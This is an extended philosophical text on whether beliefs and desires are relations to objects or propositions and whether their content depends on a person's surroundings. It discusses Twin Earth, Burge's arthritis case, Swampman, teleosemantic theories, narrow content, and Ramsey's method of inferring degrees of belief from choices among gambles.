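The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the object sought may be absent or may never have existed. Alchemists searched for the philosopher's stone, and Ann may search the hall for an umbrella that her brother has thrown away. There is no umbrella there to guide her movements or for her to reach. She might make exactly the same movements if she were looking for her keys, which are not in the hall either.

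A defender could say that Ann is looking for an umbrella if she would stop once she had one, but this no longer relates her to an actual object. The conditional must also be qualified in the same way as the behaviourist definitions of belief, since Ann would not stop if she failed to recognise the umbrella. The 1943 definition also does not obviously allow for mistakes. If a torpedo follows a decoy, the decoy guides it and is what it will reach, so on this definition the decoy is its goal, although the crew who fired the torpedo would say that it had missed.

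Morton, in *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes*, also starts with relations to things that exist, such as watching, following and finding, but he uses them differently. A lion tracking an antelope will find it by the river if it is by the river, and under the tree if it is under the tree. The lion is therefore related to a place as well as to the antelope. Morton thinks that saying the lion locates the antelope by the river is close to saying the lion knows that the antelope is by the river. The same goes for other features people track, as when a birdwatcher identifies a bird as a towhee.

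Even a false belief can consist of relations to things that exist. Morton imagines a woman who sees an object through a panel that bends the light and points a few degrees to one side of it. She is related to both the object and the place where she points, although the object isn't there. Russell proposed a similar theory in 1912, on which Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio relates him separately to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio, so it doesn't require a fact of her loving Cassio. Morton extends his account to fear. Toby's fear that a harmless spider will jump on his head consists partly in his keeping track of things he could do that would protect him if it did.

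Morton admits that it is unclear how many beliefs his approach covers. The approach is least promising when the object does not exist. Zsofia, a woman in one of his examples, may want the apple of eternal youth, but there is no such apple for her to track. Morton goes back to a that-clause to describe her desire, saying that she wants that there be such an apple and that she have it.

### Propositions, inner sentences and things that do not exist

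*Is Intentionality a Relation?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) presents the main choices as a conversation. Concretus holds that thinking about the singer Justin Bieber is a relation to Bieber himself. Abstractus objects that people also think about Santa Claus and Pegasus, and that these thoughts have different contents although neither has an existing object. Concretus could reply that only thoughts about existing things are relations, but there is no reason to make this division except to save the theory. A thought about Santa Claus seems the same sort of thing to the thinker as a thought about Bieber, and it affects inference and behaviour in similar ways. It is also unclear how a relation to Bieber could bring him to mind, since some relations to him, such as living on the same planet, do not.

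Abstractus thinks that the object of the relation is a proposition or something equally abstract. Ann then has a false proposition to believe on a dry day. The view can also account for Ava's case, if Frege was right that propositions are made up of ways of thinking of things. "Hesperus" might go with the thought of a star that shines in the evening, and "Phosphorus" with the thought of one that shines in the morning.

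The relation to a proposition is harder to understand. On the usual assumptions, abstract things have no effects, yet what Ann believes affects what she does. Frege said that people grasp propositions but gave no detailed account of how. By 1918 Russell was saying that "obviously propositions are nothing". Abstractus replies that properties are abstract too, and they make a difference to the concrete world because things have them. Perhaps thinking is a second relation of this sort. A third character, Mentalicus, answers that having a property may not be a relation at all, and that introducing another special relation just to account for thought leaves thought as mysterious as before. This seems right, but it only points out a missing explanation and does not show that there is no such relation.

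The logician Arthur Prior noticed that fearing that something is so differs from fearing a proposition. Cardinal Bellarmine might have feared that the earth moves, but he presumably did not fear any proposition. Grzankowski (2016), in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, solves this puzzle by distinguishing the content of a state from its object. If John fears that his party will be poorly attended, that proposition is the content of his fear, and if it were true, things would be as he fears. If someone feared a proposition the way people fear dogs, the proposition would be the object of the fear, and its truth would be irrelevant. The distinction allows propositions to be the contents of fears, but it also means that a relation to a proposition is not a relation to what the state is about, such as the weather in the case of a belief about the weather.

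Followers of Alexius Meinong allow people to stand in relations to things that do not exist. On their view, there is such a thing as Santa Claus, but he does not exist. Russell objected that if every description picks out something that fits it, then "the existing golden mountain" does too, so there is an existing golden mountain. Meinongians can avoid this by restricting which descriptions count, but their view still fits ordinary desire poorly. Someone who wants some sloop or other does not want a non-existent sloop, and a non-existent umbrella would not keep Ann dry. In the dialogue, Concretus wants a beer and complains that what he wants is concrete, not a proposition. Abstractus replies that no theory can supply the concrete thing he wants, because Concretus has no beer.

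Fodor's inner sentences exist and have effects. If an attitude is a relation to one of them, Ava could believe something about Venus under one name but not under another, because she could have two inner names for it and only one might appear in a sentence stored as a belief. However, this account fits Bellarmine's fear no better than the account on which attitudes are relations to propositions, because he wasn't afraid of a sentence in his head either.

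Grzankowski deals with this while answering another puzzle of Prior's. It seems that fearing Sally is a relation to Sally if she exists, that it isn't if she doesn't, and that fearing her is the same sort of thing either way. These claims can't all be true. Grzankowski's answer is that fearing Sally consists in a different relation, which he might call fearing*, to a name-like representation that is about Sally. Someone who fears Sally always stands in this relation to the representation, and is indirectly related to Sally through it if she exists. Either way, he fears Sally and not the representation. This is probably the best way to keep some relation in every case. It requires a representation about Pegasus to differ from one about Sherlock Holmes even though neither exists, and Grzankowski leaves open whether they differ in form, role in thinking or origin.

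### Believing without a thing believed

Prior himself rejected the first step of the relational argument. He divided "Ann believes that it is raining" into "Ann", "believes that" and "it is raining", so that no part of it names a thing believed. "Believes that" joins a name to a sentence, so it works like a verb at one end and like "and" at the other. "Ann believes something" still follows, but "something" need not stand for an object. If Ann is irascible and Ben is not, there is something that Ann is and Ben is not, but this doesn't show that being irascible is a relation. Prior's analysis also explains why "Sara hopes the proposition that Galileo is right" isn't grammatical. Critics such as Quine found it hard to understand "there is something" unless there are objects for it to range over. Even if they are wrong, Prior's analysis of the report leaves open what sort of state Ann is in.

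Adverbialists try to analyse thinking without treating it as a relation to an object. Someone who has a limp walks in a certain way and is not related to an object, the limp. An adverbialist says that thinking of a unicorn is likewise a way of thinking, and might call it thinking "unicornly". On this view, a person can think unicornly even if there are no unicorns, and can think Hesperus-ly without thinking Phosphorus-ly, although Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus.

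The best-known difficulty is the many-property problem, which Frank Jackson raised in 1977. Suppose Ann thinks of a red square and a green circle, while Ben thinks of a green square and a red circle. The adverbialist describes both of them as thinking redly, squarely, greenly and circularly.

One reply is to treat "red-squarely" and "green-circularly" as single adverbs, so that Ann and Ben think in different ways. But if Ann thinks of a red square, it follows that she thinks of something red. That inference would fail if "red-squarely" were a single word, because "red" would be no more a meaningful part of it than "cat" is of "catalogue".

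Another reply is to divide Ann's thinking into two episodes, one that happens redly and squarely and another that happens greenly and circularly. This pairs the colours with the right shapes, and we can infer that she thinks of something red by leaving out "squarely". But it doesn't explain the difference between believing that Brutus stabbed Caesar and believing that Caesar stabbed Brutus, since both beliefs seem to have a Brutus part, a Caesar part and a stabbing part.

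Mentalicus replies in the dialogue that every theory has to explain structure of this kind. Anyone who thinks Ann is related to a proposition about Brutus must explain how Brutus, Caesar and stabbing combine to make that proposition and not the other one. An adverbialist can say that a thought is something more than its parts, or that the whole thought is basic and the parts depend on it. Mentalicus thinks both the parts and the whole are basic. His reply is a fair answer to someone who thinks the problem refutes adverbialism, but it does not solve the problem. If the adverbialist gives the state enough structure to distinguish the two beliefs about the stabbing, it begins to resemble one of Fodor's inner sentences. The remaining dispute would be largely about whether to call that structure part of Ann's thinking or something she is related to.

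Grzankowski has further objections to treating each attitude as a separate non-relational state. If Jones fears Sally and John fears Mary, they have something in common. If John fears Sally and Jones loves her, John fears someone Jones loves. We can say "John fears Sally and Mary", though we can't sensibly say "John ran a marathon and a company", which suggests that "fears" stands for the same thing whether John fears Sally or Mary. An adverbialist can answer that John and Jones are both fearing, in different ways, just as a waltz and a tango are both dancing. The inference that John fears someone Jones loves is harder to explain, since it is about a person whom one man fears and the other loves.

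Mendelovici, like Mentalicus, thinks that what a person thinks is an aspect of her own thinking, so Ann and Ben do not strictly believe the same thing. Their beliefs have the same type of content, as two people can have the same limp, and Mentalicus thinks this is enough for them to agree or disagree. He has more trouble explaining truth. If what Ann believes is an aspect of her mind, it is puzzling that its truth should depend on rain. Mentalicus answers that Ann accepts, perhaps without realising it, certain conditions under which her thoughts are true. Abstractus asks how she could do this without already having thoughts about the world. Mentalicus suggests that she can start by referring directly to her own mental states and build on that.

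Bourget favours the view that contents are abstract. Abstractus claims that this view has the advantage here, because a proposition is true just when things are as it represents them. Mentalicus replies that this is a further claim about propositions, which a theory of what people have in mind does not by itself establish. Even so, Mendelovici's account seems weakest here, because Ann's belief is mistaken on a dry day, and it is hard to see why that should depend on her accepting anything further about her beliefs.

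### Labelling beliefs as we label temperatures

One can accept that reports of belief are relational but deny that beliefs are. "The soup is at 60 degrees Celsius" relates the soup to a number. But being that hot does not consist in being related to the number 60, which we use only to say how hot the soup is. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), and Robert Matthews, in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), compared propositions with numbers used in this way. According to Grzankowski, Matthews holds that reports of attitudes are relational but the attitudes themselves are not.

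Numbers can represent temperatures because relations among numbers mirror relations among temperatures. A temperature scale assigns a number t(x) to each object x so that x is hotter than y if and only if t(x) > t(y), and so that equal differences in temperature get equal differences in number. More than one assignment meets these conditions. If t gives the Celsius readings, 1.8t + 32 gives the Fahrenheit ones. Some facts about the numbers therefore don't correspond to facts about the temperatures. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50. The step from 20°C to 40°C, however, is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C on both scales, so that ratio does reflect a relation among the temperatures.

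Propositions imply and contradict one another, and a person's beliefs tend to produce and drive out other beliefs. If the two patterns match well enough, we can use a proposition to say which belief Ann has, much as Loar used propositions to label causal roles. "Ann and Ben believe the same thing" is then true in the way that "the soup and the tea are at the same number of degrees" is true. We can use a number to give the soup's temperature without supposing that the soup grasps the number, and likewise we can use a proposition to say what Ann believes without having to explain how she grasps an abstract object.

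The analogy does not explain why a particular proposition is the right label for Ann's state. We can say what it is for one thing to be hotter than another without mentioning numbers, since heat flows from the hotter to the colder when they touch. A supporter of the analogy needs to describe the corresponding facts about Ann without using propositions. The pattern of inferences is not enough, as swapping rain and snow showed for Loar's labels. Nor does the analogy explain why beliefs can be mistaken, since soup at 60 degrees is not about the number 60 or anything else and can't be mistaken.

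Numbers also differ from propositions when we swap one name for another name of the same thing. If sixty is the number of Ann's house, we can correctly describe the soup's temperature in degrees Celsius as the number of Ann's house. But "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" would have to be different labels for Ava's states, even though both names refer to Venus, and anyone who uses them must explain what difference in Ava they correspond to.

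Even if belief is not a relation to a proposition, it may still depend on things outside the believer, as weight depends on a gravitational field.

### Wanting an umbrella and loving a person

"Ann wants an umbrella" and "Ann loves her brother" contain no that-clause, so they pose a separate question. *Advantages of Propositionalism* defends the view that wanting a thing is always wanting some state of affairs involving it. Jenny and Charles both desire the same film star, but Jenny wants to make love to him and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. It would be odd to say that they want the same thing. Rover, a dog, desires some meat and desires Lassie. He tries to eat the meat and mate with Lassie. If we mention only the objects of his desires, we can't explain why he doesn't do the reverse.

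Someone who thinks that desires are for things could distinguish different kinds of desiring, such as desiring-to-eat and desiring-to-wear. But then there would be as many kinds of desire as there are things to do with an object, and we would need to explain why all of them lead to action and give pleasure when we imagine satisfying them. A simpler view is that they are all desires and differ in what would satisfy them. Thagard objected that a dog can't represent itself or a relation such as eating. The reply is that whatever makes a dog try to eat a piece of meat helps to make its desire a desire to eat the meat, even if the dog never thinks about eating in the abstract.

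"Ann wants an umbrella" is probably short for something longer, though *Advantages of Propositionalism* admits that there is no formula for filling it in. Usually she wants to have an umbrella and use it, but even that may leave something out. Grzankowski mentions someone who says truly that he wants to catch a fish, although one too small to eat wouldn't satisfy him. Similarly, a doll's umbrella wouldn't satisfy Ann.

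The same treatment works for some other attitudes. Missing Athens might be believing that one has left and having an unsatisfied desire to be there. Adam, who is afraid of snakes, gets more frightened when a snake comes closer, but not when it coils into the shape of the second letter of his name. This suggests that he fears being near snakes. Grzankowski had argued that someone who had never met a snake could still fear them because of a disposition left by evolution, without differing in his propositional attitudes from someone who lacks the fear. But even an innate fear has to respond to some situations and not others, and a description of the situations it responds to will look much like a proposition.

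Love is harder to reduce. A belief can be true and a desire can be satisfied, but Grzankowski points out that it makes no sense to ask when John's love for Sally is accurate or satisfied. He concludes that love has an object but no propositional content. *Advantages of Propositionalism* leaves the matter open, but suggests that loving someone might just be having a rich collection of propositional attitudes about them, such as wanting them to be happy for their own sake. A conscientious nurse may want that for a patient she doesn't love, so the collection would have to include much more. No one has yet given a full list, though this may only be because love is complicated.

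Either way, Ann loves one particular man, and would not be content with another who matched him in every detail. If an exact duplicate of Ann had grown up with an exact duplicate of her brother, the duplicate would love a different man, although she would be no different from Ann inside.

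## Testing whether content depends on surroundings

Ann's duplicate loves a different man, but perhaps only because a different man was there. In *Other Bodies*, Tyler Burge describes a similar case, in which Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for an apple that looked the same but was rotten inside, his belief would have been false instead of true. Burge thinks the content in Alfred's mind would still have been the same, but he would have applied it to a different apple.

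Surroundings would matter much more to belief if changing them could change a belief's content. Philosophers test this with the duplicate test, in which they imagine changing one thing outside a person and nothing inside her. If the content of her belief changes in even one case, then what is inside her doesn't determine that content. If it doesn't change, we can conclude much less, because some other outside change might have made a difference.

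### Another liquid

The best-known case comes from *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), in which Putnam describes Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth at that time, has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings and the same interior monologue. Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his twin's applies to XYZ, even though scientists would not discover the difference for about another fifty years.

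Putnam was attacking two assumptions that philosophers had held together, that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. He meant psychological states in the narrow sense, which a person could be in even if no other individual existed. Jealousy as we ordinarily understand it is a psychological state only in the wide sense, since Ann can't be jealous of Ben unless Ben exists. If both assumptions were true, two people in the same narrow state would have to apply "water" to the same things.

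Putnam argues that an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 was making a mistake, though nobody could yet detect it. On his account, people teach the word by pointing to samples, and they intend it to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what their community calls "water". It may take a lot of research to find out whether something is the same liquid. This is his reply to the objection that in 1750 the word covered any clear, drinkable liquid, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning.

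Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he described the two Oscars as having the same thoughts. Burge extends the argument to thoughts. In his version, Adam, who knows no chemistry, hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. Adam's twin says the same words to himself but hopes that there is some of the other liquid, which Burge calls "twater". Human bodies contain a lot of water, so someone from Twin Earth could hardly be an exact physical duplicate of someone from Earth. Burge therefore suggests using a substance that people don't swallow, such as aluminium. In Putnam's own version of that case, pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only an expert could tell the difference.

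Putnam uses an example from ordinary life to show that speakers rely on experts. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms. He explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, but only a few need to know how to test for gold, and the rest depend on them. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

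An opponent can refuse to accept the judgement that XYZ isn't water, which Burge calls obvious and "pretty widely shared". Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, thinks that people associate many conditions with "water": it is liquid, colourless and odourless, it supports life, it is a natural kind, it is abundant around here, and many people call it "water". XYZ meets only some of these conditions, so we are undecided about whether to call it "water". We happily go along with a philosopher who invites us to say that it isn't water, but we can also go along with one who invites us to say that the water on Twin Earth has a different chemical composition. In Lewis's view, philosophers mistook agreement with Putnam for the discovery of a fact. Putnam himself later allowed some flexibility, saying in his *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982) that whether he would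 treat the Twin Earth word as the same as ours depends on why he is translating it.

Some experiments support Lewis. Barbara Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, found that whether people call a liquid water is not closely related to how much H2O they think it contains. For instance, they thought that tea, which they don't call water, contained proportionally more H2O than swamp water. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, found that people tended to think the Twin Earth liquid is water in one sense but not in another. These studies are about what counts as water, and people might judge differently if asked what Oscar's twin believes. But the results make it hard to claim that every competent speaker would accept Putnam's verdict.

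Another way to resist is to accept that XYZ isn't water but deny that the twins' thoughts differ in content. When Ann and Ben each think "I am cold", they think in the same way about different people. Perhaps "water" similarly picks out whatever liquid is common around the thinker. Putnam said the word has an "indexical" component, like "here" or "I". Burge objects that "water", unlike those words, doesn't change what it picks out from one context to another. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth, he would be right to say "I am here" but wrong to point at a lake and say "That is water", at least if Putnam's verdict is correct.

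### Another use of a word

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) keeps the natural environment the same and changes only how other people use a word. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

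Burge then imagines that the man lives through exactly the same physical events from birth until he reports his fear to the doctor. He has the same diseases and pains, hears the same words at the same times, and says the same things to himself. But the doctors, dictionary writers and informed people around him also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints.

Burge concludes that in this second situation the man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. In his community the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept of arthritis. He has some other belief, which may well be true. The only relevant difference between the two situations is how other people use the word.

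The step most open to doubt is Burge's first, that a man who misunderstands the word "arthritis" can still have a belief about arthritis. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson says he once had a similar misconception, that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. Suppose he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both tell Smith that Carl has arthritis. Burge would say that they express the same belief. But if Smith were reporting this to a doctor trying to diagnose Carl, he ought to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes this to show that simply reporting that both men believe Carl has arthritis was not quite right, and that we usually take people at their word because it is easier.

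Burge can reply that the simple report is true but misleading. We often have to add information to a true report. If Ben believes a bridge is safe but has never looked at it, someone about to drive across should hear both facts. The patient also gives up his view instead of protesting that he had a different disease in mind, which gives Burge some support. But the patient may just be learning how to use the word, and Davidson can say that the patient's earlier belief was never quite the one his words would ordinarily express.

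Davidson's main worry is about self-knowledge. We normally know what we think without looking for evidence. If the content of the patient's belief depends on a definition he has never read, it seems he could easily be wrong about what he believes. Yet Davidson accepts Putnam's general conclusion, because he thinks a word's meaning depends partly on the circumstances in which the speaker learned it.

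### A missing past

Davidson's own thought experiment removes those circumstances. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him, which he calls Swampman. Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

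Davidson concludes that Swampman can't recognise his friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember the house. Swampman doesn't mean anything by the word "house" because he never learned it. Davidson cannot see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all. But he doesn't rule out thought in accidental or artificial creatures, because Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history.

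The verdict is convincing for remembering and recognising, since nobody can remember a house they have never encountered. But believing that there is a house over there doesn't obviously require a past encounter with one. To conclude that Swampman has no thoughts, as well as no memories, Davidson needs a view about how words and thoughts get their content. He holds that if sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he thinks that all language and thought must rest on some direct connections of this kind.

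An opponent can point out that Swampman has the right responses from his first minute. He would accept "There's the moon" whenever he saw the moon, just as Davidson would have. He lacks only the history that normally produces such a disposition, and Davidson has to explain why that history matters if the disposition is already there. Lewis grants that a similar newly formed duplicate has had no contact with the things around it, but insists that in some good sense it believes what the original believes. This seems right at least for explaining what Swampman does, since he heads for the house as if he believed there was a bed in it.

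Someone who accepts all three verdicts need not say that beliefs are literally outside the head, although Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" may suggest it. Davidson compares beliefs to sunburn. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, and another cause might leave the skin in exactly the same condition. Likewise, Ann's belief may be a state of her brain that counts as a belief about rain because of its connections with rain. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge similarly holds that meanings are in the head but that external reality helps to determine which meanings they are.

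### Running the tests on irascibility

Ann's temper would stay the same under the first two changes. A different liquid would not affect it. If everyone around her used "irascible" to mean talkative, her friends would need another word for her temper, but small provocations would still make her angry.

Swampman's case is harder to apply. If lightning turned a tree into a replica of Ann, the replica would shout at a rude waiter straight away. But if anger involves thinking one has been wronged, and Davidson is right that the replica has no thoughts yet, she can't be angry with the waiter. She would have the disposition to shout from the start, but would gain the disposition to get angry only after she had acquired enough of a past. A glass that formed by accident would be fragile immediately, because breaking doesn't require thoughts. So Davidson's verdict would make even irascibility depend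 partly on history. Anyone who finds it obvious that the replica is irascible from the start has a reason to doubt that verdict.

### How a state could get its content from outside

These cases don't explain how a person's surroundings give her states their content. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This gives Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth, since H2O causes Oscar's "water" thoughts and XYZ causes his twin's. But the sound of the neighbour's garden hose sometimes puts Ann into the same state as rain does. That state would then represent rain-or-a-hose, so Ann wouldn't be mistaken when the hose caused it. More generally, nobody could have a false belief, because anything that caused a belief would be part of what it represented. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

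Fred Dretske suggested that a state's content depends only on what it responds to while the person is learning. Ann might learn about rain from her parents, who correct her mistakes, and only later mistake water from a garden hose for rain. But the hose would have fooled her during the lessons too, if someone had turned it on. It seems arbitrary to say that her state represents only rain just because the hose happened to be off while she was learning.

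Jerry Fodor tried to distinguish the two causes by asking whether the effect of one depends on the effect of the other. If rain did not put Ann into this state, the sound of the hose wouldn't either, but rain would still put her into it if she learned to ignore hoses. The test therefore gives the right answer, that the state represents rain. But the obvious explanation of the dependence is that Ann takes the sound of the hose to be the sound of rain, and a causal theorist needs to explain it without relying on what Ann takes something to be. Twin Earth is also a difficulty, because XYZ would affect Oscar just as H2O does, and neither effect seems to depend on the other. Fodor added a condition about what had actually caused the state, which makes its content depend on Oscar's history again.

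Ruth Millikan and David Papineau appeal to biological function instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. If some mental states have the function of representing things, they can fail in a similar way, which would explain how they can be mistaken.

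The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving specks. In a pond these are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it. A state in the frog's brain responds to the speck and triggers the snap. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if that state represents a fly, or food, but correct if it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

Fodor objected that evolution can't settle what the frog's state represents. Most of the specks the frog's ancestors snapped at were flies, so we can explain their survival equally well by saying that they snapped at flies or at specks. Millikan replies that we should look at how the frog uses the state. Snapping helped its ancestors survive only when it put food in their stomachs, so she concludes that the state represents food. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system has the function of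 detecting. A frog can detect size, darkness and movement but not nutritional value, and biologists explain its vision in terms of the features it can detect. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet sees it correctly.

Part of this dispute is about whether to consider the function of the eye or of the whole feeding system, and it isn't clear that one answer must be right. A frog's state may be too crude to distinguish food from specks. But Ann can believe there is a speck on her plate without believing there is food on it, so a theory of belief has to distinguish contents more finely than the frog's evolutionary history seems to.

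Biological theories also imply that Swampman has no beliefs, because he has no ancestors and nothing selected his brain states for any function. Some defenders of these theories, including Papineau, reply that they are describing what beliefs in fact are, as chemists describe what water is. If so, the ordinary judgement that Swampman has beliefs doesn't refute their theories, any more than someone calling XYZ "water" would refute chemistry. This reply is reasonable for a theory of what belief is, but those who give it can't also claim to be analysing our concept of belief.

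### What duplicates might still share

Oscar and his twin both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and it seems natural to explain both actions the same way. This is one reason to look for narrow content, which would depend only on what is inside a person, so duplicates would share it. The content that differs between the twins is wide content. Carruthers argues that psychological explanation needs only narrow content. Stalnaker disagrees, according to *What's in the head* (2025), a course handout on his argument. If someone is walking around Boston on business, we should expect a full explanation of where he goes to mention Boston and its streets.

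Fodor at one time proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. David Kaplan had treated words such as "I" in a similar way. The rule for "I" takes us from Ann to Ann and from Ben to Ben, so the same rule gives different truth conditions to "I am cold" depending on who says it. For Oscar's thought that water is wet, the function *f* would work like this:

- *f*(Earth) = that H2O is wet
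- *f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

Oscar and his twin share *f* but live in different contexts, so their thoughts have different wide contents.

Stalnaker objects that this tells us what narrow content is supposed to do, but not how to work out which function a person's thought has or how the inside of her head determines it. There is also a question about whether a function of this kind is content at all. Ann's mass of sixty kilograms determines a function from gravitational fields to weights:

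*w*(*g*) = 60 × *g*

Ann weighs about 588 newtons on Earth and 97 on the Moon. A duplicate of Ann would weigh the same as she does in each place because they have the same mass, not because they share a "narrow weight" that would remain without gravity. Similarly, Oscar and his twin could share something that helps to determine what they believe without believing any of the same things. Fodor conceded something close to this in *Psychosemantics*, where he calls his proposal, in a certain sense, a "no content" account of narrow content. Stich uses the passage as an epigraph to *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. He also argues that narrow content would group mental states too coarsely to be useful in a scientific psychology.

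Fodor later came to think of content as information, which relates a brain to the world. Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that he then had to show how computations inside the head could keep track of such content. They add that people often don't know what a word means, but that it is harder to suppose that we don't know the contents of our own thoughts.

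Dennett suggested a way to find narrow content without assuming that there are sentences in the head. We look at how an organism works and describe the environments it would fit best. Its narrow contents are whatever is true in all such environments. Stalnaker replies that the best environment for an organism may be one in which it gets what it wants, not one in which its beliefs are true. A porcupine's quills also fit it for a world with predators, but the porcupine may be unaware of them.

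Other philosophers think that narrow content can be true or false. In *The Components of Content* (1995), David Chalmers divides what a person thinks into a relational part, which depends on her surroundings, and a notional part, which has truth conditions of its own. Roughly, the notional part of Oscar's thought is true if the clear, drinkable liquid around him is wet, whatever its chemical makeup. The notional part of his twin's thought has the same condition, applied to the twin's surroundings.

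Lewis also thinks that narrow content is genuine content, and he tries to show how ordinary reports of belief make it hard to see. Whether "Oscar believes that water falls from clouds" is true depends partly on what is inside Oscar and partly on which liquid he has come into contact with, so it can be true of him and false of his twin even if they are alike inside. But other reports are true of both. Each believes that the stuff he has heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds. Each believes that there is a famous seaside place called "Blackpool", though only one of them may have our Blackpool in mind. Lewis doubts that anyone can tell even a half-convincing story in which Oscar believes that square pegs don't fit round holes and his twin doesn't, just because they have encountered different things.

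Putnam and Burge can accept much of this, since their cases concern particular words such as "water" and "arthritis". It is more of a problem for someone who thinks that all content is wide, because they have to say that a brain in a bottle, connected only to a computer that simulates the world, shares none of Ann's beliefs even if it is exactly like her brain inside. Lewis thinks there must be some good sense in which the brain in the bottle is Ann's mental twin.

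Stalnaker doubts that we can always separate the inner and outer parts of a belief in this way, and uses footprints to explain why. A mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. We could try to define a "narrow footprint" as any foot-shaped mark, whatever caused it. But whether a mark is foot-shaped still depends on what shape feet normally are, which is not a fact about the sand. If "footprint" covered the prints of every animal, including hooves and paws, the marks might have no useful shape in common. Stalnaker concludes that the existence of narrow content is a speculative hypothesis, and that we can't infer it just from the twins being alike inside.

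The comparison fits Lewis's view, perhaps more closely than he would like. When he says that the brain in the bottle is Ann's mental twin, he means that its states have the same *typical* causal roles as hers, even though they have never played those roles in the bottle. A brain that has never been near rain can then be in a state that is a belief about rain, but only because rain typically causes states of that kind. Lewis's analysis of the belief therefore has to mention rain, even though it can leave out what this brain has encountered.

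## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

Ann takes her umbrella when she goes out. Her friends can't tell from this alone whether she is nearly sure it will rain, or thinks rain unlikely but would hate to get wet. The behaviourists' definitions failed because the same action can fit different combinations of belief and desire in this way. But someone who can watch many of Ann's choices, and arrange some of them, has much more evidence. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, whose later work gave Lewis his method of defining mental terms, described how to use such choices to measure how strong a person's beliefs and desires are.

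### Ramsey's gambles

The method comes from Ramsey's paper "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he began by criticising the economist John Maynard Keynes, who took probability to be an objective relation between propositions. Ramsey denied that anyone perceives such relations. He proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the gambles she would accept. Money is a poor unit because ten pounds matters more to some people than to others, so Ramsey measured desires first, in their own units.

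He starts with Ann's choices among outcomes and gambles, and assumes she prefers whichever option has the highest expected value. To find the expected value of a gamble, we multiply the value she puts on each possible result by her degree of belief that it will happen, and add up the products.

The first step is to find a proposition that she believes to degree one half. It must be one whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, which Ramsey calls "ethically neutral". Perhaps her brother tossed a coin this morning, and she doesn't care how it landed. She does care whether she gets a trip to Paris or a book token, and prefers Paris. He offers her Paris if the coin landed heads and the token if it landed tails, or the same prizes the other way round. Suppose she is indifferent between the two gambles. If *x* is her degree of belief in heads, and *u* gives the value she puts on each prize,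 then:

*x* · *u*(Paris) + (1 − *x*) · *u*(token) = *x* · *u*(token) + (1 − *x*) · *u*(Paris)

This rearranges to (2*x* − 1)(*u*(Paris) − *u*(token)) = 0. Since she prefers Paris, the second bracket isn't zero, so *x* must be one half. Her brother can work this out without knowing how strongly she prefers Paris.

The second step uses the coin to scale her desires. Suppose she is indifferent between getting A if heads and D if tails, and getting B if heads and C if tails. Each result has the same weight, so *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C), which means A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. Her brother can now assign 0 to one outcome and 10 to a better one. An outcome she values equally with a coin gamble between those two is worth 5. One she values equally with a coin gamble between 5 and 10 is worth 7.5, and he can keep halving the intervals as finely as he likes.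 As with temperature, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but comparisons between differences are not.

The last step is to read off her degree of belief in something else, such as that it will rain this afternoon. He offers her a gamble that she wins if it rains. Losing is worth 0 to her and winning is worth 10, and she values the gamble equally with a sure outcome worth 7. If *r* is her degree of belief in rain, then 10*r* + 0(1 − *r*) = 7, so *r* is 0.7. The general formula is:

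*r* = (*u*(sure outcome) − *u*(losing)) / (*u*(winning) − *u*(losing))

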